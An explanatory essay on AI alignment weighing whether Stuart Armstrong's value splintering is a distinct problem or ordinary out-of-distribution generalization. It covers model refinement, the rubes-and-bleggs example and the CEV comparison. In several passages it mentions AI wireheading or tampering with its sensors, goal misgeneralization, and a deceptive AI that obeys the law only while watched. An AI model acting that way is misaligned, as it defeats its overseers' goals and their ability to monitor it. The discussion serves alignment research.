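# Is value splintering a distinct problem, or ordinary out-of-distribution generalization?

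## What value splintering is and what is in dispute

Value splintering is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. It occurs when the concepts used to state a goal stop fitting together in a new situation, so the goal no longer determines what to do. Stuart Armstrong introduced the idea in a 2020 post under the broader name "model splintering"; the index *Concept extrapolation key posts* lists that post as the original. Researchers disagree about whether Armstrong found a separate problem or renamed a familiar one in machine learning, which is that trained systems often go wrong on inputs unlike their training data.

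Suppose developers want an AI that makes people happy. They have no definition of happiness to give it, so they train it on videos of happy people, which they score high, and videos of sad people, which they score low. At least two rules fit this data. The score could depend on whether people are happy (R1) or on whether there are videos of happy people (R2). Both rules give the same scores on the training videos, because happy people and videos of happy people always occur together in the data.

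Now suppose the AI becomes able to make its own videos. R2 ranks a warehouse of servers playing clips of laughter above a town of contented people, and R1 ranks them the other way round. Any of the developers could say which ranking they intended, but the AI can't determine this from the training data.

Armstrong discussed this example with Daniel Filan (2022), in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, and granted that the wrong rule has an advantage. The developers attached their scores to videos, so a rule about videos can match those scores perfectly, while the scores are linked less directly to the feelings of the people on film. Armstrong hopes the right rule is at only a small disadvantage. He said he strongly believed, but had not proved, that an AI with a decent understanding of the world could connect the scores to human happiness much more easily than to stock prices or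 the moons of Jupiter.

### Four terms

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman co-founded Aligned AI, a company that works on the problem. They separated four ideas they had earlier grouped together. In their definitions, a "model" is any picture of how the world works, whether a physicist's theory or the internal representation in a neural network.

- *Model splintering* is the breakdown of features or concepts that were valid in one model of the world when one moves to another model.
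- *Value splintering* is model splintering that leaves a goal, reward function or preference invalid or ambiguous.
- *Concept extrapolation* means extending a feature or concept from one model of the world to another. It is the proposed remedy for model splintering.
- *Value extrapolation* is concept extrapolation where the concept is a value, preference, goal or reward function.

Splintering is the failure of a concept in new circumstances, and extrapolation is the repair. They are called value splintering and value extrapolation when someone's goal depends on the concept. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these terms with the definition of death. Before the twentieth century, death was defined as a stopped heart, since permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain reliably came with it. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it,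 so a stopped heart no longer reliably came with the other two. This is model splintering. An AI police officer built around the old definition would arrest heart-transplant surgeons, which is value splintering. The later shift to brain death was an extrapolation because it kept as much of the old meaning as the new circumstances allowed.

In the happy-videos case, the bundle is "a happy person, on film". Value extrapolation would extend the developers' goal to situations where happy people and films of them no longer occur together, and would arrive at R1. This requires producing candidate readings of the goal and then choosing among them. Armstrong told Filan that producing them may well be the bigger challenge. An AI that is undecided between happy people and videos of happy people has already solved most of the problem, since someone can tell it which is right, or it can act cautiously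 and serve both.

The number of candidates depends on the new situation as well as the old data. Armstrong illustrated this with a simple image task in which each picture shows two digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program could just as well sort the pictures by the upper left curve of the top zero, or by hundreds of other fragments. Distinguishing top from bottom is useful if the program is later given pictures with a zero above a one, but other distinctions matter if the halves of digits have been swapped around.

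Much splintering is harmless. Energy in Newton's physics and energy in Einstein's are different concepts, but one is the obvious successor to the other. Temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. Armstrong placed all such cases on a continuum that runs from a car in a new colour, still plainly a car, to a change in one's basic account of what exists. When Filan asked whether something as trivial as the ever-growing Bitcoin blockchain would mean that splintering happens all the time, Armstrong said yes, and added that the number of useful and acceptable extrapolations does not grow along with the number of possible ones. The continuum makes it harder to say what is distinct about splintering, because if a repainted car is already a very mild case, no sharp line separates splintering from the everyday novelty that all machine learning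 has to handle. Armstrong's 2020 post defines splintering formally, in terms of how a reward function carries over from a coarser model to a finer one, but this definition also allows for degrees.

### The machine-learning vocabulary

A *reward function* is a rule that scores situations or actions to define what a system should pursue. A chess program might get one point for a win and none for a loss. R1 and R2 are both reward functions.

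The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples, including how often each kind appears. If the developers gathered their happy videos mostly at weddings, then white dresses and dancing dominate the distribution. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it processes in use, such as when the same AI starts to receive footage from hospital wards.

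*Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization* is how a trained system behaves on inputs unlike its training data. An AI has generalized well from the weddings if it spots a patient's quiet smile, but not if it gives a high score to every nurse in white. The problem remains unsolved, and average scores can hide it. On common tests, models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too, which suggests that misleading cues are rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces much of this pattern to grouping unlike examples together, and identifies coherent subsets of the test data where the pattern does not hold.

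*Underspecification* means that many different learned functions fit the training data equally well but give different outputs on other inputs, much as the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions and gives no reason to prefer one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. The models scored similarly on ordinary tests but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them.

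The ambiguity between R1 and R2 exists as soon as training ends, before the AI encounters anything new. This underspecification is easy to confuse with distribution shift because the shift exposes it.

D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from structural failure, where the misleading cue improves performance in training. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. In structural failure the best-scoring model is wrong, whereas in underspecification a right model is among the best-scoring ones but nothing in training distinguishes it from the others. The happy-videos example is usually presented as pure underspecification, but Armstrong admits that the video rule fits best, which makes the example somewhat more like structural failure. If one of the smiling people on film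 were a miserable actor, for instance, R2 would match the developers' high score for that clip and R1 would not.

The ambiguity is clearest in *complete spurious correlation*, where a misleading feature matches the intended one on every training example, so the two cannot be told apart from the labels. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, define concept extrapolation as a machine-learning task with this case in mind. The learner gets labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled examples from the new one, and must reproduce the intended concept in the new setting.

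When several functions fit the training data equally well, a learner's *inductive bias* determines which one it learns. This bias is often a preference for simplicity. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier trained to distinguish wolves photographed on snow from foxes photographed on grass. It may learn to tell white from green, which is simpler than telling a wolf from a fox, and then misclassify a wolf on grass.

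### Three questions in one

Asking whether value splintering is distinct from ordinary OOD generalization can mean asking whether it is a different phenomenon, whether it needs different methods, or whether it needs its own research program. People on both sides switch between these questions without saying so, and answering one does not settle the others.

Franklin and colleagues, including the idea's founders, Gorman and Armstrong, describe model splintering as a variation of out-of-distribution behaviour. It is unclear whether distribution shift accounts for every way splintering can happen. The happy-videos AI can reach the fork between R1 and R2 because its inputs change, for instance when doctored videos start to appear. It can also reach that fork with unchanged inputs, by working out that cameras, screens and people are separate things. Distribution shift is by definition a change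 in data, so if there is a separate phenomenon, it would lie in changes in the AI's understanding.

Value splintering may need unusual methods even if it is nothing more than underspecification followed by a shift. The standard remedies for misleading cues could still fail on it. As Daniels and colleagues point out, many of them give extra weight to the labelled examples in which the cue and the truth diverge, and under complete spurious correlation there are no such examples. But the methods that are needed may come from outside research on splintering. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, by Lee et al., treats the same ambiguity as a problem of robustness to distribution shift. Its method learns several functions that fit the training data but disagree on new inputs, then selects one using a little more information, such as a few labels from the new setting. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge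 it as a similar approach developed at the same time as their own.

Whether value splintering deserves its own research program depends partly on how much is at stake and who is already working on it. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong called value extrapolation "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment" and said that both mainstream AI researchers and safety researchers neglect it. He also acknowledged that it overlaps a lot with robustness, transfer learning, reward modelling and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs. These claims are compatible, because someone can regard value splintering as one kind of distribution shift and still think it needs researchers who work only on it, since this kind could make a powerful system act against its makers' intentions.

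The opposite combination is just as coherent. A change of concepts might differ from a change of data and still need no program, because AI systems will learn to manage it as they improve. A program also might not be able to stay separate. A commenter on *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, the post that announced the company, suspected that value extrapolation is about as hard as understanding machine generalization in general. If so, a group that set out to solve only value extrapolation would have to solve machine generalization as a whole.

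### Four positions

Armstrong and Gorman hold that value splintering is a central problem of alignment and needs its own research. *The Specification Trap* (2025), from outside their group, supports this view. It argues that the spread of AI changes what the categories people use to express values mean, not just how often they appear relative to one another.

A rival view treats value splintering as ordinary out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) is consistent with this view, since it classes misleading correlations that arise from underspecified data as a special case of OOD generalization.

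Others expect human feedback to resolve the ambiguity. The AI would detect that its candidate goals have diverged and ask someone which was meant. Armstrong accepts this only as a stopgap for current systems.

The remaining position is that more capable AI will handle the problem anyway. *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* argues that a system that could not cope with changes in its basic concepts could not do science reliably either, and so would lack the means to become dangerous.

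## The case for treating it as a separate problem

Armstrong's argument starts from the view that an ordinary concept like "happiness" is a bundle of features that usually occur together, not a single basic thing. The features of happiness include smiling, saying "I am happy" in a survey, having certain chemicals in the brain, and being a creature with a continuous life. *Reward splintering for AI design* compares happiness to the g factor, the measure of intelligence that psychologists derive from correlations between mental tests. Franklin and colleagues say that every concept can splinter unless it can be stated mathematically, because nothing guarantees that its features will stay together.

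The simplest reason to treat values separately from other concepts is that a definition can be good for prediction but terrible as a goal. When people use a label only to describe, changing its definition does little harm. If psychologists decided that people with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories, don't have "true happiness", the worst result would be a clumsy vocabulary. But if an AI with the goal of increasing happiness adopted the same definition, it could freely sacrifice the contentment of people with amnesia to its other goals.

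### Models and refinements

In 2020 Armstrong tried to give this picture a mathematical form. He wanted one scheme that could hold Newton's mechanics, the gas laws and the decision models of machine learning. What they share is that someone who knows some of the facts can deduce others, at least with some probability. So he wrote a model as M = {F, E, Q}:

- F is a set of *features*, the things the model keeps track of, such as the temperature in a room or whether an object is red.
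- E is a set of *environments*, the combinations of feature values for which the model is roughly valid. Newton's mechanics has mass, velocity and distance among its features, and its environments leave out speeds close to that of light.
- Q is a probability distribution over the environments. It gives quantities like Q(E₁ | E₂), the probability that the environment belongs to the group E₁ given that it belongs to the group E₂.

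Features in this scheme get their meaning mostly from Q and have none of their own. A temperature and the frequency of a beam of light are both positive numbers, with no formal difference between them. If a quantity varies with pressure, volume and amount of gas exactly as the gas laws require, then it is temperature for all practical purposes, whatever its label.

A second model M′ = {F′, E′, Q′} *refines* M if it meets two conditions. First, a map q must send environments of M′ to environments of M and reach every one of them, so that M′ covers everything M covered. The map may send several environments of M′ to the same environment of M. Second, M′ must predict at least as well as M, which one checks by comparing Q(E₁ | E₂) with Q′(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)), where q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of all environments of M′ that q sends into E₁. Here "at least as well" means some mixture of accuracy and simplicity,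 which Armstrong does not specify.

For example, let M be the ideal gas model, whose features are pressure P, volume V, temperature T and amount of gas n. Its Q is the law PV = nRT, where R is a constant, and its environments are the ordinary temperatures and pressures at which this law works. The finer model M′ adds one feature, the volume that the molecules in a mole of the gas take up. With this feature M′ can express the van der Waals equations, which differ from gas to gas. The map q drops this feature. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure are two environments in M′, and q sends both to the same environment in M. Averaged over the gases, M′ predicts at least as accurately as M, so it is a refinement.

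Armstrong told Filan about a further step, from gas laws to atoms bouncing around. If there is only one type of atom, the ideal gas law is a statistical summary of the bouncing, and the atomic model only adds detail. If there are several types, the two models usually differ slightly, so the atomic model corrects the old one as well as refining it. Armstrong would measure how much the two differ in typical environments.

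The way a model improves bears on whether splintering is separate from distribution shift. Adding environments while keeping the same features, as when a system moves from its training data to a broader test, is very close to distribution shift. A model can also gain features, as when physicists added electromagnetism to Newton's mechanics. Armstrong's definition of refinement covers both, so it can express a change of concepts with no change in the data, but it does not treat such a change as special. One reader of the 2020 post pointed out that in most deep neural networks the feature set F never changes, because the designers fix the inputs and outputs and everything the network learns goes into Q. Saying that such a network has acquired a new feature is an outsider's interpretation of what happened inside it.

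A reward function R represents the goal by assigning a score to each environment of M. When M′ replaces M, the AI needs a new reward function R′ that works with the new features. Armstrong calls R′ a *refactoring* of R if R′(e′) = R(q(e′)) for every fine environment e′ that q translates. R′ must therefore give the old score wherever the old model applied, but it may give any score to environments that the old model left out.

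### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong borrows a toy example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment. A factory handles two kinds of object, rubes and bleggs. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow in the dark. Bleggs are furry blue eggs that contain vanadium and do glow in the dark. A supervisor trains an AI to collect rubes but pays attention only to colour, so the reward function is "count red things". The AI also perceives shape, texture and glow.

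Many reward functions fit the AI's training. One family of them gives the four features red, smooth, cube and dark weights that add up to 1. A rube has all four features, so it scores 1, and a blegg has none, so it scores 0. Any such set of weights is a refactoring of "count red things", even if some weights are negative. One of Armstrong's is cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red. It gives a rube 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1 and a blegg 0, as the supervisor intended, although it subtracts a point for redness.

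| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If an AI with the last rule could manufacture objects, it would make blue cubes, because each is worth two rubes.

The faulty rule does no harm while the correlations hold. Suppose the AI sees a distant object and can tell only that it is red. Its rule treats red as a bad sign, but according to its Q, red things are smooth, dark cubes, so it expects a score of 1 and correctly classifies the object as a rube. More features don't necessarily cause trouble either. If the AI learns to tell red from reddish purple, and blue from bluish purple, the old reward still applies unambiguously, because the reddish shades belong to rubes and the bluish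 ones to bleggs. The reward splinters only when the AI's model gives some probability to objects that mix rube and blegg features.

A reward can splinter along a feature that nobody had noticed. During training, neither the supervisor nor the AI looked at the metal inside the objects. Suppose the AI later learns about palladium and vanadium, and finds that many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium. It can then work out that every rube in training contained palladium, so "collect palladium" fitted the training as well as "collect red things" did.

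### Which refactorings count

The definition so far is much too sensitive, because any change in the world would make the reward splinter. If one more ordinary rube is added to a world with a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs, "count red things" is a refactoring of the supervisor's reward, but so is "count red things except that new one", because the new rube was not in the training data. The two disagree about the new rube, so the reward has splintered. This is a version of the philosophical problem of induction.

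Armstrong fixes this by considering only *natural* refactorings. A natural refactoring approximately matches the old reward wherever the old model applied, and it has a simple definition in terms of the new features. The move from M to M′ *splinters* R if R has natural refactorings on M′ that disagree by more than a small amount. "Count red things" and "count cubes" are both natural, but they disagree about a blue cube, so moving to a world with blue cubes splinters the reward. "Count red things except that one" is not natural, so the definition excludes it.

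An earlier version of the definition counted a concept as splintered unless it had exactly one natural refactoring, so it also included concepts with no successor. Armstrong gave Filan the example of the four elements of ancient Greek physics. The prediction that a rock sinks in a pond survived, but Armstrong saw no real successor to the Greek ideas of air and fire. Filan replied that he still talks about air and fire and that people mostly agree on which everyday stuff is air. So whether a concept has died out depends partly on how far from everyday life one wants to use it.

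The repaired definition depends heavily on "simply" and "approximately". Armstrong defines neither, and he admits that the definition is full of weasel words. "Simply" could mean the length of the shortest computer program that expresses the rule, but that length depends on the features available. Suppose all the training took place at a standard temperature. The rule "count red things, but only at standard temperature" is short for an AI that tracks the difference from standard temperature, because it only has to check for zero. An AI that tracks temperature itself has to add a specific number to the rule. So two AIs with the same training and knowledge could disagree about whether a reward has splintered. "Approximately" requires a threshold for how much error to tolerate. Under a strict threshold nearly everything counts as splintering, and under a loose one the blue cubes don't. Armstrong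 suggests speaking of degrees of naturalness and degrees of splintering instead, which is sensible, but someone still has to choose the scale.

These choices determine much of the result. A learner's inductive bias already determines which of many well-fitting rules it selects, and "natural" is a name for a good inductive bias. The formalism specifies where the bias enters but not what it should be.

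Treating value splintering as a separate problem produces at least one result that isn't obvious. Suppose that every red object in training is a cube, and that an AI which perceives only colour learns to count red things. It then enters the wider world, where shape and colour vary independently, and still counts red things. Later it learns to perceive shape. Its reward has never been ambiguous. But an AI that had perceived shape from the start would see that the same training data fits two rewards, one for counting red things and one for counting cubes. The first AI is certain only because of the order in which it learned. Armstrong concludes that when a reward comes from a training environment, an AI should always check for splintering by going back to that environment, and should not rely on the latest version of its reward.

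Armstrong's *Generalised models* follows the 2020 post with four more that recast the scheme in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies maps between structures. Two years after the first post, he told Filan that he had built the formalism to reassure himself that any change in an AI's picture of the world, however strange, could be written down in a single language. He did not know whether it was useful "except as a thinking tool". He said its generality was easy to achieve, because one can easily write down toy worlds in which concepts extend well and others in which the task is hopeless, and the mathematics gives no reason to expect the real world to resemble one more than the other. He thought that question was mostly a matter for experiment. The formalism therefore shows that splintering can be described precisely in a given model, once someone chooses what counts as simple,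 but it can't show that splintering is a separate phenomenon.

### From one imperfect model to the next

Armstrong's other arguments don't depend on the mathematics. They concern what researchers should study.

Theorists who study learning agents often start with an ideal agent, such as AIXI, a mathematical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every program that could be producing its observations. They then ask how a real system can approximate the ideal, how closely an AI's current model resembles the ideal one, and how the ideal model changes with new evidence. Armstrong thinks they neglect the step from the AI's current imperfect model to its next imperfect one, which is where goals break.

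Armstrong argues that ethics has no ideal to approximate. Moral realists hope to discover the correct system and anti-realists hope to construct one, but neither has a system that a programmer could implement, or a procedure for finding one. People do have rules of thumb and some sense of which extensions of them are improvements. His favourite example, which he gave to Filan, is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote the sentence did not intend that result, but the reasoning from one to the other is fairly direct.

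Studying transitions may also be less work. If human workers remove most of the odd objects before they reach the sorting robot, the robot only needs a way to handle the few that remain, not a definition of "rube" that holds in every possible world. Similarly, we don't have to settle the ethics of keeping a race of willing slaves if no one ever creates one. An ideal can also turn out to be too narrow. AIXI, an idealized agent, considers only computable worlds, so if physics allowed machines that could compute what no ordinary computer can, its hypotheses would not include the true one. A method for getting from one model to the next might still work in that case.

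With this approach, a series of reasonable steps can lead to an unreasonable conclusion. The AI that learned colour before shape took only natural steps but ended up with unjustified certainty. Going back to the training environment each time guards against that error. It doesn't help when the training examples are too remote from the new situation to support one candidate over another, and Armstrong expects AI to create such situations.

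He also argues that ideal learners go through a change of concepts without registering it. If AIXI saw the laboratory evidence for quantum mechanics come in, it would lower the probability of programs that simulate classical physics and raise the probability of programs that simulate quantum physics. It makes the same kind of adjustment after every observation, so nothing in the calculation identifies this shift as the one after which a goal about a particle's exact position and exact speed no longer makes sense.

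Armstrong accepts that someone can always redescribe the change afterwards as ordinary Bayesian learning, in which a reasoner updates the probabilities of hypotheses it already has. He thinks this misses the difficulty, which is that the crucial feature was missing beforehand. His objection fits a learner with a limited list of hypotheses better than it fits AIXI, whose list included the quantum programs all along. AIXI's only problem is that nothing alerts it. A real system faces both problems, since it may lack the feature and also fail to register that the feature would have mattered.

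Missing features do the most damage when something never varies in training. Suppose an AI learns to tell happy humans from sad ones. Everyone in the examples is human, so the labels don't show whether being human matters, and the AI might replace people with cheerful-looking robots. Armstrong first suggests penalizing situations that would have been improbable in the training environment, such as a world full of robots, by scoring each situation e with log Q(e). A situation with a probability of one in a thousand would score about −7, and one with a probability of one in a million about −14.

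The penalty would also apply to harmless differences from the training examples. If the AI's features include the date, it would penalize every day after training ended. If all the people in the examples shared some trait, it would penalize everyone without it. Armstrong concedes that the penalty is almost certainly too restrictive to use, and suggests giving the AI more varied examples or listing the features that may change freely. The list would include the date, and for a medical AI it might include healthy digestion, if the doctors mainly want to preserve brain activity. But to write the list, people must already know which features matter, and they lacked that knowledge to begin with.

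### Knowing when to be cautious

A more practical argument is that an AI could use splintering to decide when to be more cautious. A quantilizer, one kind of cautious agent, picks at random from the best few per cent of its options, on the theory that the best-looking option is often an error or an exploit. Someone has to set that percentage, and Armstrong objects that it gives no guidance about when the agent needs more or less caution. An agent that checked its reward for splintering could act normally while all the natural readings of its goal agreed, and become careful when they diverged.

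*Reward splintering for AI design* illustrates the stages with an AI that earns its reward when people click "I'm happy with that interaction". First the AI learns that people who arrive in a good mood are more likely to click. This improves its predictions and raises no doubt about its goal. Next it learns to detect smiles, and finds that smiling people nearly always click. Its goal might now be clicks or smiles, but it doesn't have to choose, since whatever produces one produces the other. The reward splinters only when the AI sees smiling people leave without answering the survey and bored people click at random.

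The post proposes a measure to detect that last stage. The AI collects the reward functions that are simple and fit the labelled data. For each one, it estimates the best score it could achieve by pursuing that function alone. It then compares the weighted average of those scores with the best score it could achieve on a weighted mix of the functions. The gap is how much the AI loses by hedging. Suppose that an AI in the rube factory thinks "count red things" and "count cubes" are equally likely to be the right rule, and has time to make ten objects. If it can make red cubes, it scores 10 on either rule alone and 10 on the mix, so the gap is zero. If it can make only red eggs and blue cubes, it could still score 10 on either rule alone, but any ten objects score 5 on the mix. The gap is now 5, so the ambiguity affects what the AI should do. When the gap passes some threshold, the AI should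 act conservatively or ask for advice.

This measure responds to conflicts between goals and not to novelty alone, which is an advantage over a detector that flags every unfamiliar input. But it can only compare reward functions the AI has generated, so it gives no warning if the intended one is not among them.

The same post gives two complications that a simple detector of unfamiliar data could easily miss. The first is that the AI itself sometimes breaks the correlation between features. Suppose an AI police officer learned to enforce the law while the law was fixed, or at least outside its influence. If it becomes powerful enough to change the law, "enforce the law" could come to mean repealing whatever is hard to enforce. The post recommends extra caution when the AI's own choices break the correlation. The second is that new knowledge can reconnect features. An AI with separate goals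 of enforcing the law and making people happy will meet cases in which they conflict. If it then learns to recognize what its programmers approve of, it may see both goals as examples of what they approve of and infer a broader goal that settles the conflicts.

Armstrong compares his approach to value splintering with Inverse Reward Design, an existing method in which an AI treats the reward function it was given as evidence about what the designers wanted. The AI considers every reward function that could have produced that evidence, then chooses actions that score well even under the least favorable one. Armstrong describes his version as a known reward over uncertain features, whereas the older method has an unknown reward over known features. He also says that many contradictory candidates in the older method are equivalent to a lot of splintering in his. On this point, the change of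 emphasis may lead researchers to different algorithms, but it doesn't reveal a danger that was overlooked in the older method.

### One problem behind many proposals

Armstrong's most ambitious argument is that nearly every AI safety proposal fails in the same way. The designer finds a definition that captures a safety concept in ordinary situations but not in extraordinary ones.

A "low impact" AI is supposed to do its job and change little else. One version penalizes an agent for actions that change how well it could achieve a range of other goals. In typical situations, the penalty is a good measure of the agent's power and side effects, so an agent that keeps it low stays harmless. In more general situations, an agent can keep the penalty low and still gain power. The formula's meaning hasn't changed, but it no longer measures the power and side effects that the designers cared about.

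The missing part may be human values, as two tests of side effects illustrate. In one, a conveyor belt carries a piece of sushi towards a diner, and the AI should leave it alone. In the other, the belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the AI should save it. In both cases the object will soon be destroyed if the AI does nothing. The AI can't tell the two cases apart by the physical disturbance it would cause, so it has to know that people want the sushi to be eaten and the vase to stay whole.

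Wireheading, in which an AI takes control of the channel that measures its success, fits the same description. Franklin and colleagues imagine an AI that must reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. In training, a lower reading always means less carbon dioxide. Once the AI can tamper with the sensors, reducing carbon dioxide and lowering the readings become different goals. Franklin and colleagues trace two other familiar problems to the same source. One is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimize for it. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

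One reader of Armstrong's 2020 post suggested preventing splintering by defining the reward only in terms of raw sensor readings and keeping those readings unchanged through every later improvement of the model. Such a reward cannot splinter, but an AI can satisfy it by tampering with the sensors. The design therefore preserves the goal's literal definition but gives up on what people meant by it.

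Armstrong extends the pattern to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Suppose researchers conclude that a network recognizes pandas by white hair on the body and black hair on the arms. They could give the network a list of examples that fit this interpretation, without training it on them, and have it raise a flag whenever its concept of a panda diverges from theirs. If someone alters a picture of a gibbon so that the network classifies it as a panda, the picture lacks that hair pattern, so the network flags it.

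Armstrong connects this to a worry of Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, who expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations much more easily than its goals. Armstrong told Filan that a gain in ability is, among other things, a change in the AI's model of the world. He said the result will be "hideously wrong" if the goal keeps its old definition while the model changes, but that part of the alignment problem is solved if the goal changes too. He therefore puts concept extrapolation at the very centre of alignment.

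Armstrong himself was suspicious of how broad this pattern was. He had connected almost every recent post he had read on AI safety to model splintering, and warned that "cure-alls cure nothing". His definition makes such connections easy, because any proposal that works in one setting and fails in another involves some move between models. Finding the pattern everywhere is therefore weak evidence that the problems share a cause, and weaker evidence that they share a solution. Filan asked whether work on pictures of happy faces would teach anyone how to extend a concept like equality before the law. Armstrong answered that it might, and that if he already knew, he would have a decent theory of how to do it.

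### Necessary, almost sufficient, neglected and tractable

The founders of Aligned AI claim that value extrapolation is neglected, that it is "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment, and that researchers can make progress on it. Each claim needs its own support, and some have more than others.

The argument that value extrapolation is necessary is an objection to the popular plan of first learning how to make a powerful AI do anything at all safely, and adding human values later. Yudkowsky's test for such an AI is to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to their cells, without killing everyone on Earth as a side effect. Armstrong replies that even this task requires human values, because a powerful AI can't avoid affecting the world and only human values determine which effects are large or dangerous. Suppose the work shifts the Earth's balance very slightly, so that in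 a billion years the planets follow noticeably different orbits. Killing every human being would displace far less mass, but people care a great deal about staying alive and don't care about the orbits. The AI must also decide what to do with its tools when it has finished, including who, if anyone, may use them.

This shows that a safe and powerful AI needs some knowledge of human values, but not how much. Critics answer that an AI could get by with what a well-meaning assistant knows and ask about the rest. Armstrong himself told Filan that there is perhaps a 40 per cent chance that someone can find a formula for wireheading that barely refers to values. It would use the fact that a wireheading AI controls something small, its measuring device, when its reward is supposed to depend on something much larger. If such a formula exists, designers could rule out wireheading directly. Armstrong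 would gladly count this as part of value extrapolation, but the term would then cover any method that works.

The claim that value extrapolation is "almost sufficient" has less support. The argument is that an AI that extends values well could start from a modest set of imperfect examples and draw the right conclusions by itself. This assumes that the AI would also act on the values it has extended. When people asked about the company's plans, Armstrong said that progress elsewhere would help his project, and named interpretability and inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal its training was meant to instil. He expected the help to run both ways, so that solving a tenth of the problem by his route would bring more than a tenth of the progress. This supports treating value extrapolation as one valuable contribution among several, but not as almost sufficient.

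As evidence that the problem is neglected, Armstrong reported that he and his colleagues had to come up with most of the key concepts themselves. But people who approach a familiar problem from a new angle also need new terms. To show neglect, one would have to name a problem that is not studied in the neighbouring fields.

The case for tractability was that the team had produced those concepts quickly and that people extend their values all the time. A commenter on the founding post doubted the second reason. People extend their values among many others of roughly equal power, where cooperation benefits them and someone who goes badly wrong usually loses power before doing the most harm. Their record is therefore weak evidence about an AI with no equals. Armstrong replied that he gave the intuition little weight and treated it as a lead worth following up.

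Another commenter asked Armstrong how he would know that he had succeeded. Armstrong compared this to asking NASA in 1968 how it knew that it could land on the moon, when it had solved many of the component problems and had good theory for the rest. For value extrapolation, he would want an AI that does well wherever people can test it fully, for instance by running a school from a list of moral principles. He would also want strong theory for the extreme cases, adversarial attempts to break the method, and checks of the AI's internals to confirm that it works as expected. The commenter thought that alignment researchers were already aiming for most of this, apart from the theory of extreme cases, and Armstrong agreed that the list was not very novel. So if value extrapolation is a separate problem, it must be because it needs that theory, which did not yet exist in 2022.

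### Is it coherent extrapolated volition again?

Some readers thought they had seen the idea before. Yudkowsky had long ago proposed that a powerful AI should carry out humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, were smarter and had more self-control. A commenter on the founding post remarked that extrapolating human values correctly is more or less the definition of CEV, and asked what progress there had been in the past decade.

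Armstrong replied that the two proposals extrapolate different things. CEV extrapolates a person, first working out what an improved version of someone would be like and then deriving the values from that. He has criticized this approach because the improvement might slide towards a bad end state, though he thinks Yudkowsky's later version is less prone to this. Value extrapolation extends features and concepts from one model to another. It requires no theory of human psychology, and an AI could begin without knowing that humans exist. CEV also depends on *symbol grounding*, a secure connection between an AI's internal symbols and the things they stand for, because an AI has to know what a person is before it can improve one. Armstrong hopes value extrapolation will help supply that connection. The commenter accepted that the similar names had caused the confusion. Another commenter still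 thought the two were basically the same idea.

Armstrong is right about methods and near-term uses. A program can extend the concept of a rube to an unfamiliar object, but it makes no sense to ask what an idealized rube would want. CEV also has to combine the wishes of all humanity into something coherent. Armstrong planned instead to satisfy one person first and generalize from there, and he thought a low-impact AI might never need to combine anyone's values.

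The difference shrinks as the AI grows more capable. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, the AI at first asks people for advice whenever its reward splinters. Later it can predict their answers, and it knows it can determine those answers by choosing its questions, so people have nothing left to teach it. It then extends their values by its own judgement and by what it has learned of their *meta-preferences*, their views about how their values ought to develop. The post calls this completing the process of idealization. Armstrong describes the aim as having an AI construct reasonable extensions of human values, and contrasts that with aligning it to values people would ideally hold. But an AI that extends someone's values according to that person's own standards for improving them is doing much of what Yudkowsky asked for. Though it starts from the concepts instead of the person, it still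 has to decide which improvements the person would endorse.

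## The case that it is ordinary out-of-distribution generalization

A critic can describe what goes wrong in the rube factory without using the word "value". The training examples fit many functions, including "count red things" and "count cubes". The learner's inductive bias selects one of them, and that function gives wrong answers when colour and shape no longer occur together. The same account explains why a program trained to find pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays does worse on another hospital's, and that explanation requires no theory of values. On this view, a goal learned from examples is a learned function like any other, and value splintering is the usual failure of such functions on unfamiliar inputs, with more at stake.

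Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* applies this reasoning to AI safety as a whole. Developers wouldn't normally release a system that misbehaved in training, so if it misbehaves after release, the likely cause is some difference between the two settings. The same reasoning covers deceptive AI. Suppose a paperclip-making AI obeys the law only while people supervise it. People can observe that its good behaviour did not generalize from supervised to unsupervised situations, even though they can't observe its "true goal".

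Plaut also accepts the ambiguity that Armstrong emphasizes. A robot learns to make coffee on a counter that only ever holds mugs and ingredients, and one day there is a vase in the way. The robot's training is compatible with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Plaut sees this ambiguity as a normal consequence of distribution shift. If that is right, value splintering can't be a separate problem merely because a goal has several incompatible readings.

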